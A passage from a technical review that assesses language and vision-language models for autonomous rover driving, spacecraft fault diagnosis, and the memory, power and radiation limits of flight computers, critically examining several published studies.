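NoMaD was at a disadvantage because it cannot take a target position as input. The researchers could only pick whichever of its suggested paths ended closest to the target, and they treat NoMaD as a reference point instead of an equal competitor. They did not test OWLS against AutoNav or a similar planner, so the results do not show that OWLS would improve on what Perseverance already has.

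The most common failure occurred because OWLS keeps no map from one image to the next, so it has no record of a rock that has left the camera's view. It also treats the strip of ground directly in front of the rover, which the camera cannot see, as fully drivable. Its assumption that the ground is flat causes errors on steep terrain, and in one run the software treated a slope as a cliff.

Small changes in wording could also disable the system. When the researchers replaced "ground" with "area" or "region", SAM 3 usually marked nothing as drivable, and success fell to zero on both rovers. Grounded SAM 2 gave similar results with either word. Engineers could find this problem before launch by testing the exact wording with the model the rover will use. A rover that marks nothing as drivable stays where it is, which is often acceptable during an outage.

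The opposite error, marking hazards as drivable, is harder to notice. Given the word "surface", SAM 3 achieved its best result on the Moon, a 90% success rate, by marking more than 97% of the image as drivable. The test counted whether the rover reached its target and did not directly penalize hitting a rock, so a description that leads the model to miss hazards can score well on terrain with few of them.

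The researchers also ran SAM 3 on real pictures from Perseverance and Pragyan. It generally separated the ground from rocks and slopes but mistook a deeply shadowed area for an obstacle. They judged these results by eye because there are too few labelled images to score them properly.

### Driving directly from camera images

Unlike these two designs, a vision-language-action policy chooses the path itself. It is a vision-language model trained further to produce movements. Huang and Gao (2026), in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, built one to drive a lunar rover up to a landing module and dock with it. "End-to-end" means a single trained network turns camera images into a path, without a separate hazard map or path planner.

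The policy uses Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It takes up to a minute of images from one camera and an overhead map that software stitches together from earlier images. It outputs ten waypoints spaced 0.8 metres apart and estimates how far the rover can safely drive before running the model again. A simple controller then follows the waypoints.

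Huang and Gao trained the policy to imitate an expert program in 2,787 simulated scenarios, about 53 hours of driving. The program had access to the true position of every hazard, whereas the policy had to work from images. The training also included many near-failures, such as a rover about to hit a boulder, so that the policy could learn to recover.

In 100 new scenarios with clear images, the rover docked 90% of the time and hit a hazard 10% of the time. With the estimate of safe distance, it needed about 8 inferences per successful docking. Running the model every two metres gave almost the same results but took about 17. When the rover always drove eight metres between inferences, it docked 72% of the time and hit a hazard 21% of the time.

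The baseline was a modular system that estimates depth from two cameras, identifies objects, builds a hazard map and searches it for a path. Huang and Gao had tuned it until it docked in all 20 practice scenarios. They then degraded the images with either simulated dust or a mix of glare and other lens effects, each at three strengths. The policy docked more often than the modular system in five of the six conditions.

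| Strongest disturbance | Policy hit a hazard | Modular system hit a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Dust hiding 50% of the image on average | 42 of 100 runs | 65 of 100 runs |
| Glare and lens effects | 33 of 100 runs | 46 of 100 runs |

These results support the main argument for end-to-end control. In a modular system, an error in estimating depth can produce a false hazard map, which then leads the planner to a bad decision. A policy that goes straight from images to waypoints avoids that chain of errors. But the baseline's object-recognition model was trained only on clean images, which may explain part of its decline. It is also unclear how much the policy benefited from the vision-language model's earlier training on images and text, because the study did not test the same design without that training.

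Even the better system hit hazards far too often for a vehicle that might share the site with astronauts. Huang and Gao suggest training the policy to stop when it is very uncertain about what is in view. As tested, it could reverse a short distance but had no such stop command.

Engineers can also learn more from the modular system's failures than from the policy's. Under the strongest lens effects, the modular system failed 83 times, and the researchers could tell that in 50 of those cases it had not located the docking port. For the policy, they could count collisions but often could not determine what led to them. They propose having the model describe the hazards and its plan in words. That might help, although the model's explanation might not match what produced the path.

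The policy sometimes recovered from a premature turn or moved to look around an obstacle, although no training example had shown the whole manoeuvre. This could help when something unexpected happens during an outage, but it also means engineers can't list in advance everything the rover might do.

### What engineers can still check

| System | What the model produces | What remains conventional |
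|---|---|---|
| Perseverance drives | Waypoints and commands | Simulation and review on Earth, AutoNav, fault protection |
| Mode switching (Cheng and colleagues) | A terrain label | Path planning, plus hazard mapping in the two slower modes |
| OWLS (Ku and colleagues) | A score for each pixel | Path planning and wheel control |
| Lunar docking (Huang and Gao) | Waypoints and a safe driving distance | Following the waypoints |

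Mode switching and OWLS both keep a conventional path planner that engineers can test on many terrain maps, which is an advantage over the docking policy. But even a planner that works correctly can route the rover into a rock if the map is wrong. OWLS gets its whole map from the model and has no depth measurements that could reveal errors in it.

Mode switching keeps an independent source of information only while the rover is in one of its slower modes, where other sensors map the hazards. The "flat" label turns that mapping off, so a single wrong label could leave the rover driving without obstacle detection. Keeping detection on in every mode would prevent this but reduce the rover's speed somewhat.

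Engineers could add a similar safeguard to the docking policy by comparing its waypoints with a separate hazard map before the rover moves. This would be a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor can replace the policy's output with a safe action. But the monitor would need reliable hazard data of its own, and in Huang and Gao's tests, the software that built such a map performed worse than the policy in dust and glare. A monitor that relied on that software might stop the rover for hazards that weren't there, or miss real ones.

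How much that matters depends on what the rover loses by stopping. False alarms do little harm if the rover can safely wait, so there is little reason to give up a planner that engineers can check. The case for a policy that works better in poor visibility is stronger when the rover is running out of power.

### Ground that looks safe

All of these systems rely mainly on the terrain's appearance or shape. Soft sand under a firm-looking crust may not show up in either, as happened with Spirit. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that a camera cannot directly measure how much weight the ground will bear or how much the wheels will slip.

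Claude identified sand ripples in orbital images, and the drivers then used closer pictures to refine the route around them. This is evidence that a vision-language model can help plan a route around visible sand. It doesn't show how often the model would miss a ripple field, or whether it could detect sand hidden beneath a crust.

The system with three navigation modes could make this hazard worse. It prompts GPT-4V to assess rocks and slopes, and a smooth sheet of sand has neither. The correct label would be "flat", so the rover would cross the sand at its highest speed without looking for hazards. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system mainly assesses the shape of the terrain and gives little weight to other properties.

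OWLS could in principle use a more specific description than "ground", such as "firm ground". But Ku and colleagues note that current models respond best to descriptions of appearance rather than of the physical properties that determine whether a rover can cross the terrain. The docking study counts collisions with boulders, people and other rovers, and driving into craters, but does not include soft soil as a hazard.

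A more relevant test would include patches of ground that look the same but differ in strength, and would count how often the rover gets stuck. None of the three studies reports such a test. To do well, a model would need data besides camera images, such as wheel slip or motor current. Some researchers have trained terrain models on a robot's own driving, but, as Ku and colleagues point out, this requires experience on the terrain in question.

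Perseverance's flight software now includes tables of expected wheel slip, according to Verma. Slip well above those values gives the rover a warning that no image could have provided, although by then its wheels are already on the soft ground. A fixed slip limit that stops the rover would therefore still be useful during an outage, even if a vision-language model had chosen the route.

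## Language models that diagnose faults and choose actions

A fixed limit on wheel slip can stop a rover before it digs itself in, but someone still has to work out what happened and how to get the rover moving again. After a fault, operators on Earth study the telemetry, consult manuals, settle on a likely cause and send commands. Several research groups have tried using language models to do this work. Most of their tests have used simulated spacecraft, with the models running on cloud services or workstations.

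### From telemetry to action

In most designs, the language model handles only part of a loop that conventional software runs. In a hypothetical power fault, a small satellite left Earth's shadow 20 minutes ago, so its battery should be recharging, but the voltage is still low. The next contact with the ground is five hours away.

The low voltage has to be detected before a model can diagnose it. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a design for autonomous underwater vehicles, which also lose contact with their operators. Conventional software runs the vehicle until a detector finds its performance outside the expected limits, and only then calls the language model. In *PHOENIX*, Islam and Moraliyage (2026) propose a system for small satellites and use a similar low-voltage example. A dip in battery voltage is normal as a satellite enters shadow, but a dip 20 minutes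 after it returns to sunlight suggests a fault. They argue that threshold checks can't make this distinction. A single threshold can't, but engineers could give a monitor one limit for shadow and another for sunlight.

Software then turns the telemetry into text. It has to be selective, because hours of raw readings from every sensor would overwhelm the model. The underwater design includes the state of the mission and the vehicle, recent sensor readings, the condition of the motors and other actuators, and a list of available recovery actions. For the satellite, the text might contain these readings:

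| Reading | Value |
|---|---|
| Usable battery charge | 9 watt-hours |
| Solar panel A | 5 watts, averaged over an orbit |
| Solar panel B | 0 watts |
| Power use | 8 watts, including 4 for the camera |
| Direction to the Sun | Normal |
| Next contact | In 5 hours |

The software should also do the arithmetic. Here it would calculate that the satellite uses 3 watts more than it generates, so the battery will be empty in three hours, two hours before the next contact. Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares (2025), in *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program*, gave their model precalculated directions of motion because it handled large numbers poorly.

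Next, in a step called retrieval, the software searches manuals, flight rules and records of earlier faults for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Typically, a program has already converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The software converts a description of the fault in the same way and picks the passages with the closest lists. Here it might find that panel B has a backup regulator, and that a flight rule forbids switching regulators while the camera is on. Engineers can correct a manual without retraining the model, but if the search misses the flight rule, the model has to answer without it. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system by Campanelli and Hiebl that combines retrieval, telemetry analysis and command tools in a simulated operations environment. An operator confirms each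 command before the system executes it, which nobody could do during an outage.

The model now has to find an explanation that fits all the readings. A dead panel, a failed regulator, a broken current sensor or a satellite pointing the wrong way could each make panel B read zero. The low battery makes a broken sensor unlikely, and the normal Sun direction rules out most pointing errors. That leaves the panel and its regulator. This telemetry can't show which one failed, so a good answer would name both. On Earth, this step relies on senior specialists who know the history of past faults, according to *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026).

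The model has to reply in a fixed format so that other software can use the answer. Designers often choose JSON, a text format made up of named fields. One field might hold the diagnosis and another the actions, which the model has to choose from a list. For the satellite, a sensible choice is to turn off the camera and then switch panel B to its backup regulator.

The software checks the reply before executing anything. The underwater design checks the plan's format, which catches garbled answers but not wrong ones. Software on the satellite could also apply the flight rule about the camera and recalculate the power budget. With the camera off, the satellite would use 4 watts and generate 5, so it would survive even if the backup regulator didn't help.

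After the switch, the software reads the telemetry again. If panel B produces power, the regulator was at fault. If it doesn't, the panel is probably the cause, and the camera stays off until operators can investigate. The software also needs a limit on the number of attempts, after which it puts the satellite into safe mode. Otherwise, the model could keep trying fixes while the battery drains.

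A conventional rule could have done most of this. Many satellites already turn off instruments when the battery runs low, and that alone would have saved this one. The model also tried to recover the panel, but engineers could have written a rule for that too if they had anticipated the fault. The main reason to use a language model is that it might handle faults engineers didn't anticipate, though these are also the hardest to include in a test.

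### Finding faults in telemetry

Some evidence suggests that language models should not be used to detect the fault. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested open-source models on data from simulated star sensors and gyroscopes, which measure a spacecraft's orientation and rotation. Each simulation ran normally for 1,500 seconds and then with a fault for 500. The faulty sensor's reading froze, shifted by a constant amount or gradually drifted from the true value.

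The models did well when examining a single signal, although specialized detection programs did better. When the models had to examine several related signals together, their alarms were close to random guesses in accuracy. Adding a few worked examples to the input helped a little, and retrieving background knowledge made no significant difference.

Liu and colleagues also tried the models on a real anomaly from a spacecraft in orbit. The models raised the alarm promptly but also gave false alarms. Worked examples reduced the false alarms, while retrieval made them worse. A false alarm on the ground wastes an engineer's time, but during an outage it could lead the model to try to repair a healthy spacecraft.

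Good results on a single signal are of limited use because real faults tend to show up in many signals at once. Islam and Moraliyage use 14 years of telemetry from a European Space Agency mission. Specialists marked 200 events in the data, of which 118 were true anomalies, and the average event affected about 18 channels.

PHOENIX would nevertheless have a small language model watch all the sensors every few seconds. Islam and Moraliyage plan to take one of two candidates, with 1.1 and 1.3 billion parameters, and train it further on telemetry, including artificial examples of rare faults. They chose further training over retrieval because of the findings by Liu and colleagues, but they may be reading too much into those findings. Liu and colleagues tested whether retrieval helps a model spot anomalies in a series of numbers. Retrieval might still help with the different task of looking up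 the right procedure for a known fault.

Islam and Moraliyage haven't yet evaluated the trained model, so it is unknown whether the extra training would solve the problem with multiple signals. Their baseline, a conventional detector that needs only 59 kilobytes of memory, scored 88.8% on the same mission's data by a measure that weights false alarms more heavily than missed faults.

They did simulate another part of the design, which stores each fault with its repair and reuses the repair when a sufficiently similar fault occurs. After the first 30 days, about 62% of the anomalies in the telemetry matched an earlier one. They estimate that skipping the model in those cases would save 439 joules over the whole dataset, or about two and a half minutes of running time at the 3 watts they assume for the model.

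That small saving comes with a considerable risk. Islam and Moraliyage write that the store holds repairs that worked, but their published algorithm applies the model's repair and saves it without checking whether it worked. The satellite could then repeat a wrong repair without consulting the model again. The algorithm also has no safety check before a repair, even though people can't help during an outage. On the ground, by contrast, two further AI agents have to approve every command before transmission.

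### Ten fault scenarios

De Curtò and colleagues tested only the choice of action, not fault detection. They gave three models, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-A22B, ten fault scenarios based on their mission designs. Each prompt contained the mission's name, its Autonomy Necessity Score, the communication delay, the time available, a numerical description of the fault and a list of options. The models replied in JSON with a decision, a confidence between 0 and 1, their reasoning, and a judgment of whether acting without ground control was justified.

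Each model answered each scenario three times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is, for a total of 180 calls. The researchers compared the majority answer at the lower temperature with the answer they had derived from engineering calculations.

| Model | Correct answers | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| Qwen3-A22B | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
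| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. They also somewhat understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the scenarios were a random sample of possible faults, when the researchers wrote all ten. The 180 calls don't make the result more certain, since most repeat the same questions. De Curtò and colleagues plan a larger test with at least 30 scenarios and answers checked by specialists.

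In one scenario, the clocks drifted in a swarm of 100 tiny spacecraft near Jupiter. Llama and Qwen chose to correct the clocks immediately, when the right answer was to tolerate the drift. The correction would have taken eight minutes, and the loss of science time would have outweighed the benefit. Neither option was dangerous, so a check against safety limits would not have caught the mistake. De Curtò and colleagues suggest retrieving tables of mission parameters to give the model the numbers it needs. A short conventional program that compares the two options might work as well.

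In another scenario, a buoy on Titan had 10% less power than it needed, and DeepSeek consistently chose to continue all of the buoy's scientific work. Software that checks the power budget could have rejected that choice, as in the satellite example.

The experiment's most important result is that the models were poorly calibrated and overconfident, meaning that their stated confidence was higher than how often they were right. Together, the three models were right in 19 of 30 cases (63%), but their confidence averaged 0.84 when they were right and 0.82 when they were wrong. Because these averages are so close, a rule that accepted only confident answers would stop few errors. For example, both models that got the clock scenario wrong gave a confidence of 0.92.

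The paper's results table lists the same two confidence figures for every model, and the same stability (the share of repeated answers that agreed with the majority), 0.989. Each model gave 30 answers at the lower temperature, so its own stability had to be a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 0.967 or 1. One dissenting answer among the three models' 90 gives 0.989, so the stability figure must be an average across the models. The confidence figures probably are too, and readers can't tell from the published numbers whether one model is better calibrated than the others.

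Asking the same model again would also hardly help, because the answers were so stable. Only one of the 90 individual answers differed from the corresponding majority answer, yet 11 of the majority answers were wrong.

De Curtò and colleagues measured an average response time of 1.96 seconds, within the 2 seconds they had allowed for a radiation-hardened computer, and conclude that the models are fast enough for use on board. But they ran the models through a cloud service, so the result doesn't show how fast a flight computer could run them or whether it could hold them in memory. They also write that all 180 calls finished within 2 seconds, which doesn't follow from the average. Speed matters less in many outages anyway, because there is more time to respond; the satellite with the failed panel had three hours.

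The models' advantage over always choosing the most cautious option is also doubtful. A baseline that did this scored 0%, which De Curtò and colleagues treat as evidence that the models add value. But that score also means the most cautious option was wrong in all ten scenarios. The test therefore can't show whether a model would recognize a fault that calls for safe mode, which is often the right response on real spacecraft.

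### Agents in Kerbal Space Program

Each of the ten scenarios ended with the model's answer. Researchers have also tested the whole loop, in which the model acts and then responds to the results, in Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly realistic orbital mechanics. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Toronto, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a simulated spacecraft orbiting Saturn's moon Enceladus. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the thesis includes detailed logs of what went wrong.

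GPT-4 operated the spacecraft through a text console. It wrote brief reasoning and a command, read the result, and wrote the next command. It could also set an alarm and pause until the spacecraft reached a certain point in its orbit. The design called for software checks on each command, on whole sequences of commands, and on the immediate safety of the spacecraft.

| Task | Successful runs | Average tokens per run |
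|---|---|---|
| Take a temperature reading below 100 kilometres | 4 of 5 | 54,087 |
| Take two readings in different orbits | 2 of 5 | 127,357 |
| Recognize that a requested landing is impossible | 3 of 5 | 104,441 |

Maranto gives the middle success rate as 45%, but the list of runs shows two successes in five, or 40%. Five runs per task are too few to establish the thesis's conclusion that GPT-4's planning got worse as missions became more complex, though it is plausible. Maranto also measures complexity by the number of tokens, which rises when the model goes wrong. The longest run used 250,978 tokens, partly because GPT-4 got stuck in a loop over the order of its manoeuvres.

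In the one failed attempt at the simplest task, GPT-4 lowered the orbit's lowest point to about 95 kilometres, then took the reading immediately, at an altitude of about 147 kilometres. The telemetry included the correct altitude both before and after the reading, but GPT-4 still treated the requirement as met. Every command was valid, so software could have caught the error only if someone had written a check for that particular mission requirement.

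The console also refused any manoeuvre that would take the spacecraft below 50 kilometres. In all five runs of the impossible task, GPT-4 hit this limit and searched the documentation for another way to land. The limit prevented a crash, but it didn't stop GPT-4 from using up propellant in one run, when it lowered the orbit to 51 kilometres before recognizing that it couldn't land.

Maranto describes three roles for a model. A supervisor steps in only when a serious fault can't wait for the ground, a scientist interprets data and suggests observations, and a pilot has primary control. The thesis recommends the supervisor and scientist roles for near-future models because they carry less risk. But Maranto tested only the pilot role and based this judgement on the pilot's failures, so it is unknown how much safer the other roles would have been.

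Carrasco and colleagues gave their models a narrower task in the same game, chasing another spacecraft that tried to escape. At each step, software converted the positions, velocities and remaining fuel into text, and the model replied with a function call, a structured command that set the direction of thrust. The agents came second in a public competition.

At first, GPT-3.5 failed in 37.5% of runs, mostly because it made errors in the function call. The researchers then added a worked example and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the failure rate dropped to zero. In one version of the chase, the average closest distance fell from 328 metres to 22 metres.

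They also trained LLaMA-3-8B, a model small enough to run on a workstation, on 50 flight logs from a simple steering program. In the same chase, it came within 30 metres of the target on average, slightly closer than the program it had learned from, which came within 36. A conventional control method came within 48 metres and a human player within 6. The result shows that a language model can take part in a control loop, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could find the cause of a fault, because a chase requires constant steering rather than diagnosis.

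One version of the GPT agent regularly overshot the target. The researchers traced this to their prompt, which wrongly advised accelerating towards the other spacecraft. A similar mistake in a flight rule or manual could mislead an onboard model, and nobody could correct the text during an outage.

### GUIDE and rules that change between attempts

In *GUIDE*, Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such instructions through experience. Their system revises a "playbook" of written rules in the model's input, leaving the model itself unchanged. They tested it in another Kerbal scenario, in which the model's spacecraft had to get close to a target while avoiding a guard.

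A small, fast model controls the spacecraft. After a batch of attempts, a larger model reviews telemetry and reasoning from selected attempts, mostly failures, and suggests changes. A further step turns these into rules to add, update or remove. The software keeps several versions of the playbook and chooses which one to try next by calculating, for each version *k*,

score_k + c√(log N / n_k)

where score_k reflects how well the version has done so far, n_k is the number of times the software has tried it, N is the total number of trials and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for versions with few trials, so new playbooks get a chance.

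Under one rule, if a guard was approaching and within about 220 metres, the model was to stop moving forward and thrust sideways or vertically until the distance grew. Ordinary software checked these conditions and added the rule to the model's input only when both held.

The researchers compared GUIDE both with a simple program that keeps the spacecraft moving towards its target and with the same model working without a playbook. Lower scores are better.

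| Guard's behaviour | Model without playbook | GUIDE's best playbook | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chases the spacecraft | 415,000 | 72,200 | 37,300 |
| Switches between chasing and defending | 537,000 | 84,900 | 16,000 |
| Defends the target, version 1 | 22,800,000 | 50,700 | 29,200,000 |
| Defends the target, version 2 | 19,500,000 | 34,900 | 16,200,000 |

(The paper's supplement appears to swap the labels of the top and bottom rows. The table follows the main text.)

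GUIDE outperformed the fixed prompt in every case, though the difference in the second row was not statistically significant. The simple program beat GUIDE whenever direct pursuit worked well. GUIDE did better than the program when the guard stayed near the target, which sometimes forced the spacecraft to back off and try again.

The size of that advantage is hard to interpret. The published formula for the score is

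S = d_target² + 10⁶ / (d_guard + 0.1)

where the two values of d are the closest distances in metres to the target and the guard. The second term can't exceed 10 million, and at the distances reported, the first is far too small to bring the average to 20 million. The scoring probably includes a further penalty that the paper doesn't mention. The distances are easier to interpret. In the last scenario, the average closest distance to the target fell from 258 to 52 metres, while the distance to the guard rose from 8 to 29.

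Revising the playbook further didn't always improve it. In the third scenario, where lower scores were better, the best playbook scored 50,700 and the next version scored 7.85 million. A new set of rules therefore needs testing before anyone relies on it, and a spacecraft can't make practice attempts during a power fault. GUIDE would be more useful on the ground, where engineers could develop a playbook in simulation, review it and transmit it before an outage.

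Engineers might then find that they don't need the language model aboard. A rule that links a measured distance to a particular thrust is close to an ordinary fault response. They could write it as conventional code and test it like any other flight software.

### Preset responses and repairs from the ground

Boeing has taken a more cautious approach. In January 2026, it announced that its engineers had prototyped a language model application on space-grade hardware (Boeing, 2026). A small open model, tuned for low power, summarizes telemetry in plain language and alerts operators to problems. Boeing expects future versions to run quick self-checks, suggest fixes and take "safe, preset steps" when the spacecraft can't reach the ground.

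If the steps are preset, engineers can test every action in advance, but the model could still choose the wrong one or act at the wrong time. A Boeing vice president says the AI could carry out verified responses "without being pre-programmed", which presumably means that engineers would prepare the responses but not specify every situation that calls for them. Boeing has published no accuracy figures and was still defining its safety rules at the time of the announcement. The prototype is evidence that such a model can run on this kind of computer, but it doesn't establish whether the model makes good decisions.

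Another option is to keep the model on Earth and make better use of each contact. SatMend, by Luo and colleagues, uses language models on the ground to repair software on groups of satellites. During an outage, the models keep analysing the information they already have, and other software tests the repairs they propose. At the next contact, the system sends one satellite any repairs that are ready, and that satellite passes them on to the others, even after contact ends. A separate program on each satellite installs the repairs and checks whether they worked.

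In simulations with 16 to 64 satellites, SatMend restored 192 of 224 faulty applications within ten minutes, compared with 124 for the best of the other repair systems tested. The faults were in software on a testbed, where a repair can be checked by running the program again. Checking a repair to a damaged solar panel is much harder. SatMend also depends on the satellite surviving until the next contact, so it could not have saved the one in the power example, whose battery would have run out two hours too early. A fixed rule that turned off the camera would have kept it running long enough for people to help.

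## Flight computers, memory, power and radiation

Most of the models that diagnosed simulated faults ran on cloud services or workstations. To do the same work during a communications outage, a model has to fit in an onboard computer's memory, run on the power the spacecraft can spare, and keep working while radiation changes bits in that memory. Perseverance's main computer has 256 megabytes (MB) of working memory, which is too little for even a modest language model that needs about 4 gigabytes (GB).

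### Flight processors and commercial accelerators

Perseverance runs its flight software on a RAD750, a radiation-hardened version of a desktop processor from the late 1990s. Hardened chips lag far behind commercial ones, partly because the space industry buys too few chips to justify special manufacturing processes for the newest generations (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026, *Safe-NEureka*). Missions also favour processors whose quirks engineers already know, and the RAD750 has flown since 2005.

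NASA started the High Performance Spaceflight Computing project to develop a successor to current flight processors with at least 100 times their capacity. In 2022 it chose Microchip to build the chip. Microchip announced the design in 2024 and planned to supply samples to its first customers in 2025. Engineers then have to test the samples under radiation and build boards and flight software around them, so the chip lacks a flight record comparable to the RAD750's.

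A commercial edge accelerator, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, is a small module that runs neural networks in robots, drones and cameras.

| | RAD750, as on Perseverance | High Performance Spaceflight Computing chip | Jetson Orin NX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most about 400 million instructions per second | About 2 trillion 8-bit operations per second (design figure) | Up to 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second (advertised) |
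| Working memory | 256 MB | Depends on the board | 16 GB, read at about 100 GB per second |
| Power | About 5 W, or 10 W with its board | Varies, since software can turn off unused parts | 10 to 25 W |
| Radiation | Withstands a total dose of at least 200,000 rad | Hardened version for deep space, cheaper version for low orbits | No rating for space |

(The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.)

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce each token. A model with 8 billion parameters so needs about 16 billion operations per token. Even if the RAD750 completed one operation per instruction, it would take 40 seconds to produce a token and more than three hours to produce a 300-token answer. The model would also need 16 times as much memory as Perseverance has.

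The model would therefore probably run on a separate accelerator, while the radiation-hardened flight computer continued to handle fault protection. If the accelerator crashed or overheated, the flight computer could turn it off and carry on. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which flew on Mars with a phone processor, provides some precedent for using commercial electronics there.

### Memory and speed

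A model's weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters, take up most of its memory. At 4 bits each, 8 billion parameters need

8,000,000,000 × 4 / 8 = 4,000,000,000 bytes, or 4 GB.

The same model needs 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format on Earth.

Memory also limits how fast the model generates text, because the processor has to read essentially all the weights again for every new token. With 4 GB of weights and memory that delivers 100 GB per second, the model can produce at most 25 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer takes at least 12 seconds. The accelerator's advertised speed hardly matters, because 25 tokens per second requires only about 0.4 trillion operations per second, a small fraction of the 100 trillion in the table.

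The same calculation for other sizes gives these limits:

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Tokens per second at 100 GB/s | Time for 300 tokens | Energy at 30 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 0.55 GB | 182 | 1.6 s | 0.01 Wh |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 25 | 12 s | 0.1 Wh |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 2.9 | 105 s | 0.9 Wh |

The smallest model is the same size as one that Islam and Moraliyage considered for small satellites. The largest is the size of Llama-3.3-70B, which did best in de Curtò and colleagues' ten fault scenarios. It would not fit into the Jetson's 16 GB, and at this bandwidth it could produce about six tokens in the 2 seconds that the test allowed for an answer. DeepSeek-V3, another of the three models tested, has 671 billion parameters and would need about 336 GB. The test scores therefore do not show what a model small enough to fly could do.

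A real system would be somewhat slower than the figures in the table. Storing weights at 4 bits requires scale factors, which can add half a bit per weight and bring the 8-billion-parameter model to 4.5 GB. The model also needs memory for its key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token it has read or written. For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, so 8,000 tokens of telemetry and manual pages add about 1 GB. The processor then has to read about 5.5 GB for each new token, which lowers the limit to 18 tokens per second.

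Before writing anything, the model has to process its input. It can handle many tokens at once, so this step depends on arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth. For 8,000 tokens, it needs about 128 trillion operations, which takes 6.4 seconds at 20 trillion per second. Retrieving fewer but more relevant passages saves time and memory.

Any of these times would be short enough for the satellite with three hours of battery left. Even with memory that delivers only 25 GB per second, an 8-billion-parameter model could write 300 tokens in 48 seconds. A model that steers a rover has much less time, but for decisions like the satellite's, a hardened chip with enough memory might be good enough even if it were several times slower than a commercial accelerator.

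### What quantization costs

Quantization saves memory by rounding a model's weights. Software usually divides the weights into small groups and finds a scale for each group. Suppose the weights in one group lie between −0.7 and 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the software can store each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7 and multiply it by a scale of 0.1 when the model runs. A weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2. One unusually large weight can erase the differences among the others in its group. If this group also contained a weight of 7, the scale would have to be 1, and 0.234 would become 0.

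Rounding errors partly cancel when a model adds up thousands of products, so they usually reduce its accuracy without destroying it. Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured this loss in *Not All Errors Are Equal* for Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. They used 8-bit integers in one type of layer and left the rest of the model at 16 bits. Accuracy fell from 85.20% to 84.39% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 84.00% to 82.93% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage.

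This is a mild form of quantization. The 4 GB model would use 4 bits in nearly every layer, which leaves 16 possible values per weight instead of 256. Huang and colleagues did not test that. General benchmarks are also weak evidence of whether a model still reads telemetry correctly. Engineers would have to run their own fault scenarios on the exact quantized model that will fly, because two 4-bit versions of the same model can make different mistakes.

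### Power and heat

An accelerator module with its board and storage could plausibly draw 30 W, so a 12-second answer would use 360 joules, or 0.1 watt-hours. The satellite with the failed panel had 9 watt-hours left and was losing 3 watts. One answer would use about 1% of that charge and make the battery run out two minutes sooner.

If the accelerator were left on and drew 5 watts while idle, it would use 25 watt-hours in the five hours before the next contact, nearly three times what the battery held. Ordinary software would therefore have to watch for faults and turn the accelerator on only when needed. Loading 4 GB from storage at 0.5 GB per second would add 8 seconds.

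The satellite must also be able to supply 30 W at once, although its working panel produced only 5 W. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Infrastructure in Space* that accelerators can briefly draw far more than their average power, which is risky when they share a supply with radios, heaters and instruments. These peaks are harder to supply when the battery is low, which may be the reason for consulting the model.

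Nearly all of that power turns into heat. On Earth, a fan can blow the heat away from a computer, but in a vacuum it has to flow through the structure to a surface that radiates it into space. At 27°C, an ideally placed surface with a typical coating radiates about 410 watts per square metre. Radiating 30 W continuously therefore takes about 0.07 square metres, a square 27 centimetres on a side. One face of the smallest standard satellite, a 10-centimetre cube, can radiate only about 4 W.

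The 360 joules from a single answer would warm a kilogram of aluminium by only 0.4°C, but heat does limit a model that runs continuously, for example to watch telemetry or steer a rover. Li and colleagues argue that designers should therefore measure onboard computing in units such as useful inferences per orbit instead of peak operations per second, citing temperature and power readings from a satellite.

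### What radiation does to a chip

Radiation gradually damages chips by leaving electric charge in their insulating layers, which changes how the transistors switch and can eventually stop them from working. Engineers measure this accumulated exposure as the total dose. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 150 rad per year for a well-shielded chip in its proposed low orbit. On the surface of Mars, Curiosity measured about 8 rad per year early in its mission. The RAD750's tolerance of 200,000 rad is far more than a Mars rover needs, though it matters near Jupiter, where trapped radiation is much more intense.

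A single particle can also cause an immediate fault. As it passes through the silicon, it leaves a trail of charge that can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or disturb a calculation in progress. This is a soft error, which makes a value wrong but doesn't damage the chip. Some particles instead trigger latch-up, a runaway current that can destroy a chip unless the power is cut quickly. Total dose alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a commercial chip will survive.

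Tedeschi and colleagues explain that the smaller transistors in newer chips need less charge to flip but also present a smaller target for particles. The risk per bit may therefore stay about the same or fall, but a modern accelerator has so many more bits that its overall error rate rises. Because the cells are packed closely together, one particle is also more likely to flip several at once.

Many soft errors have no effect, because the program never uses the changed value or rounds the difference away. Others crash the program, but a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that stops responding, can deal with most crashes, and the spacecraft loses only time. Silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally with a wrong result, is more dangerous during an outage because the flight computer receives no error signal.

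### How many bits might flip

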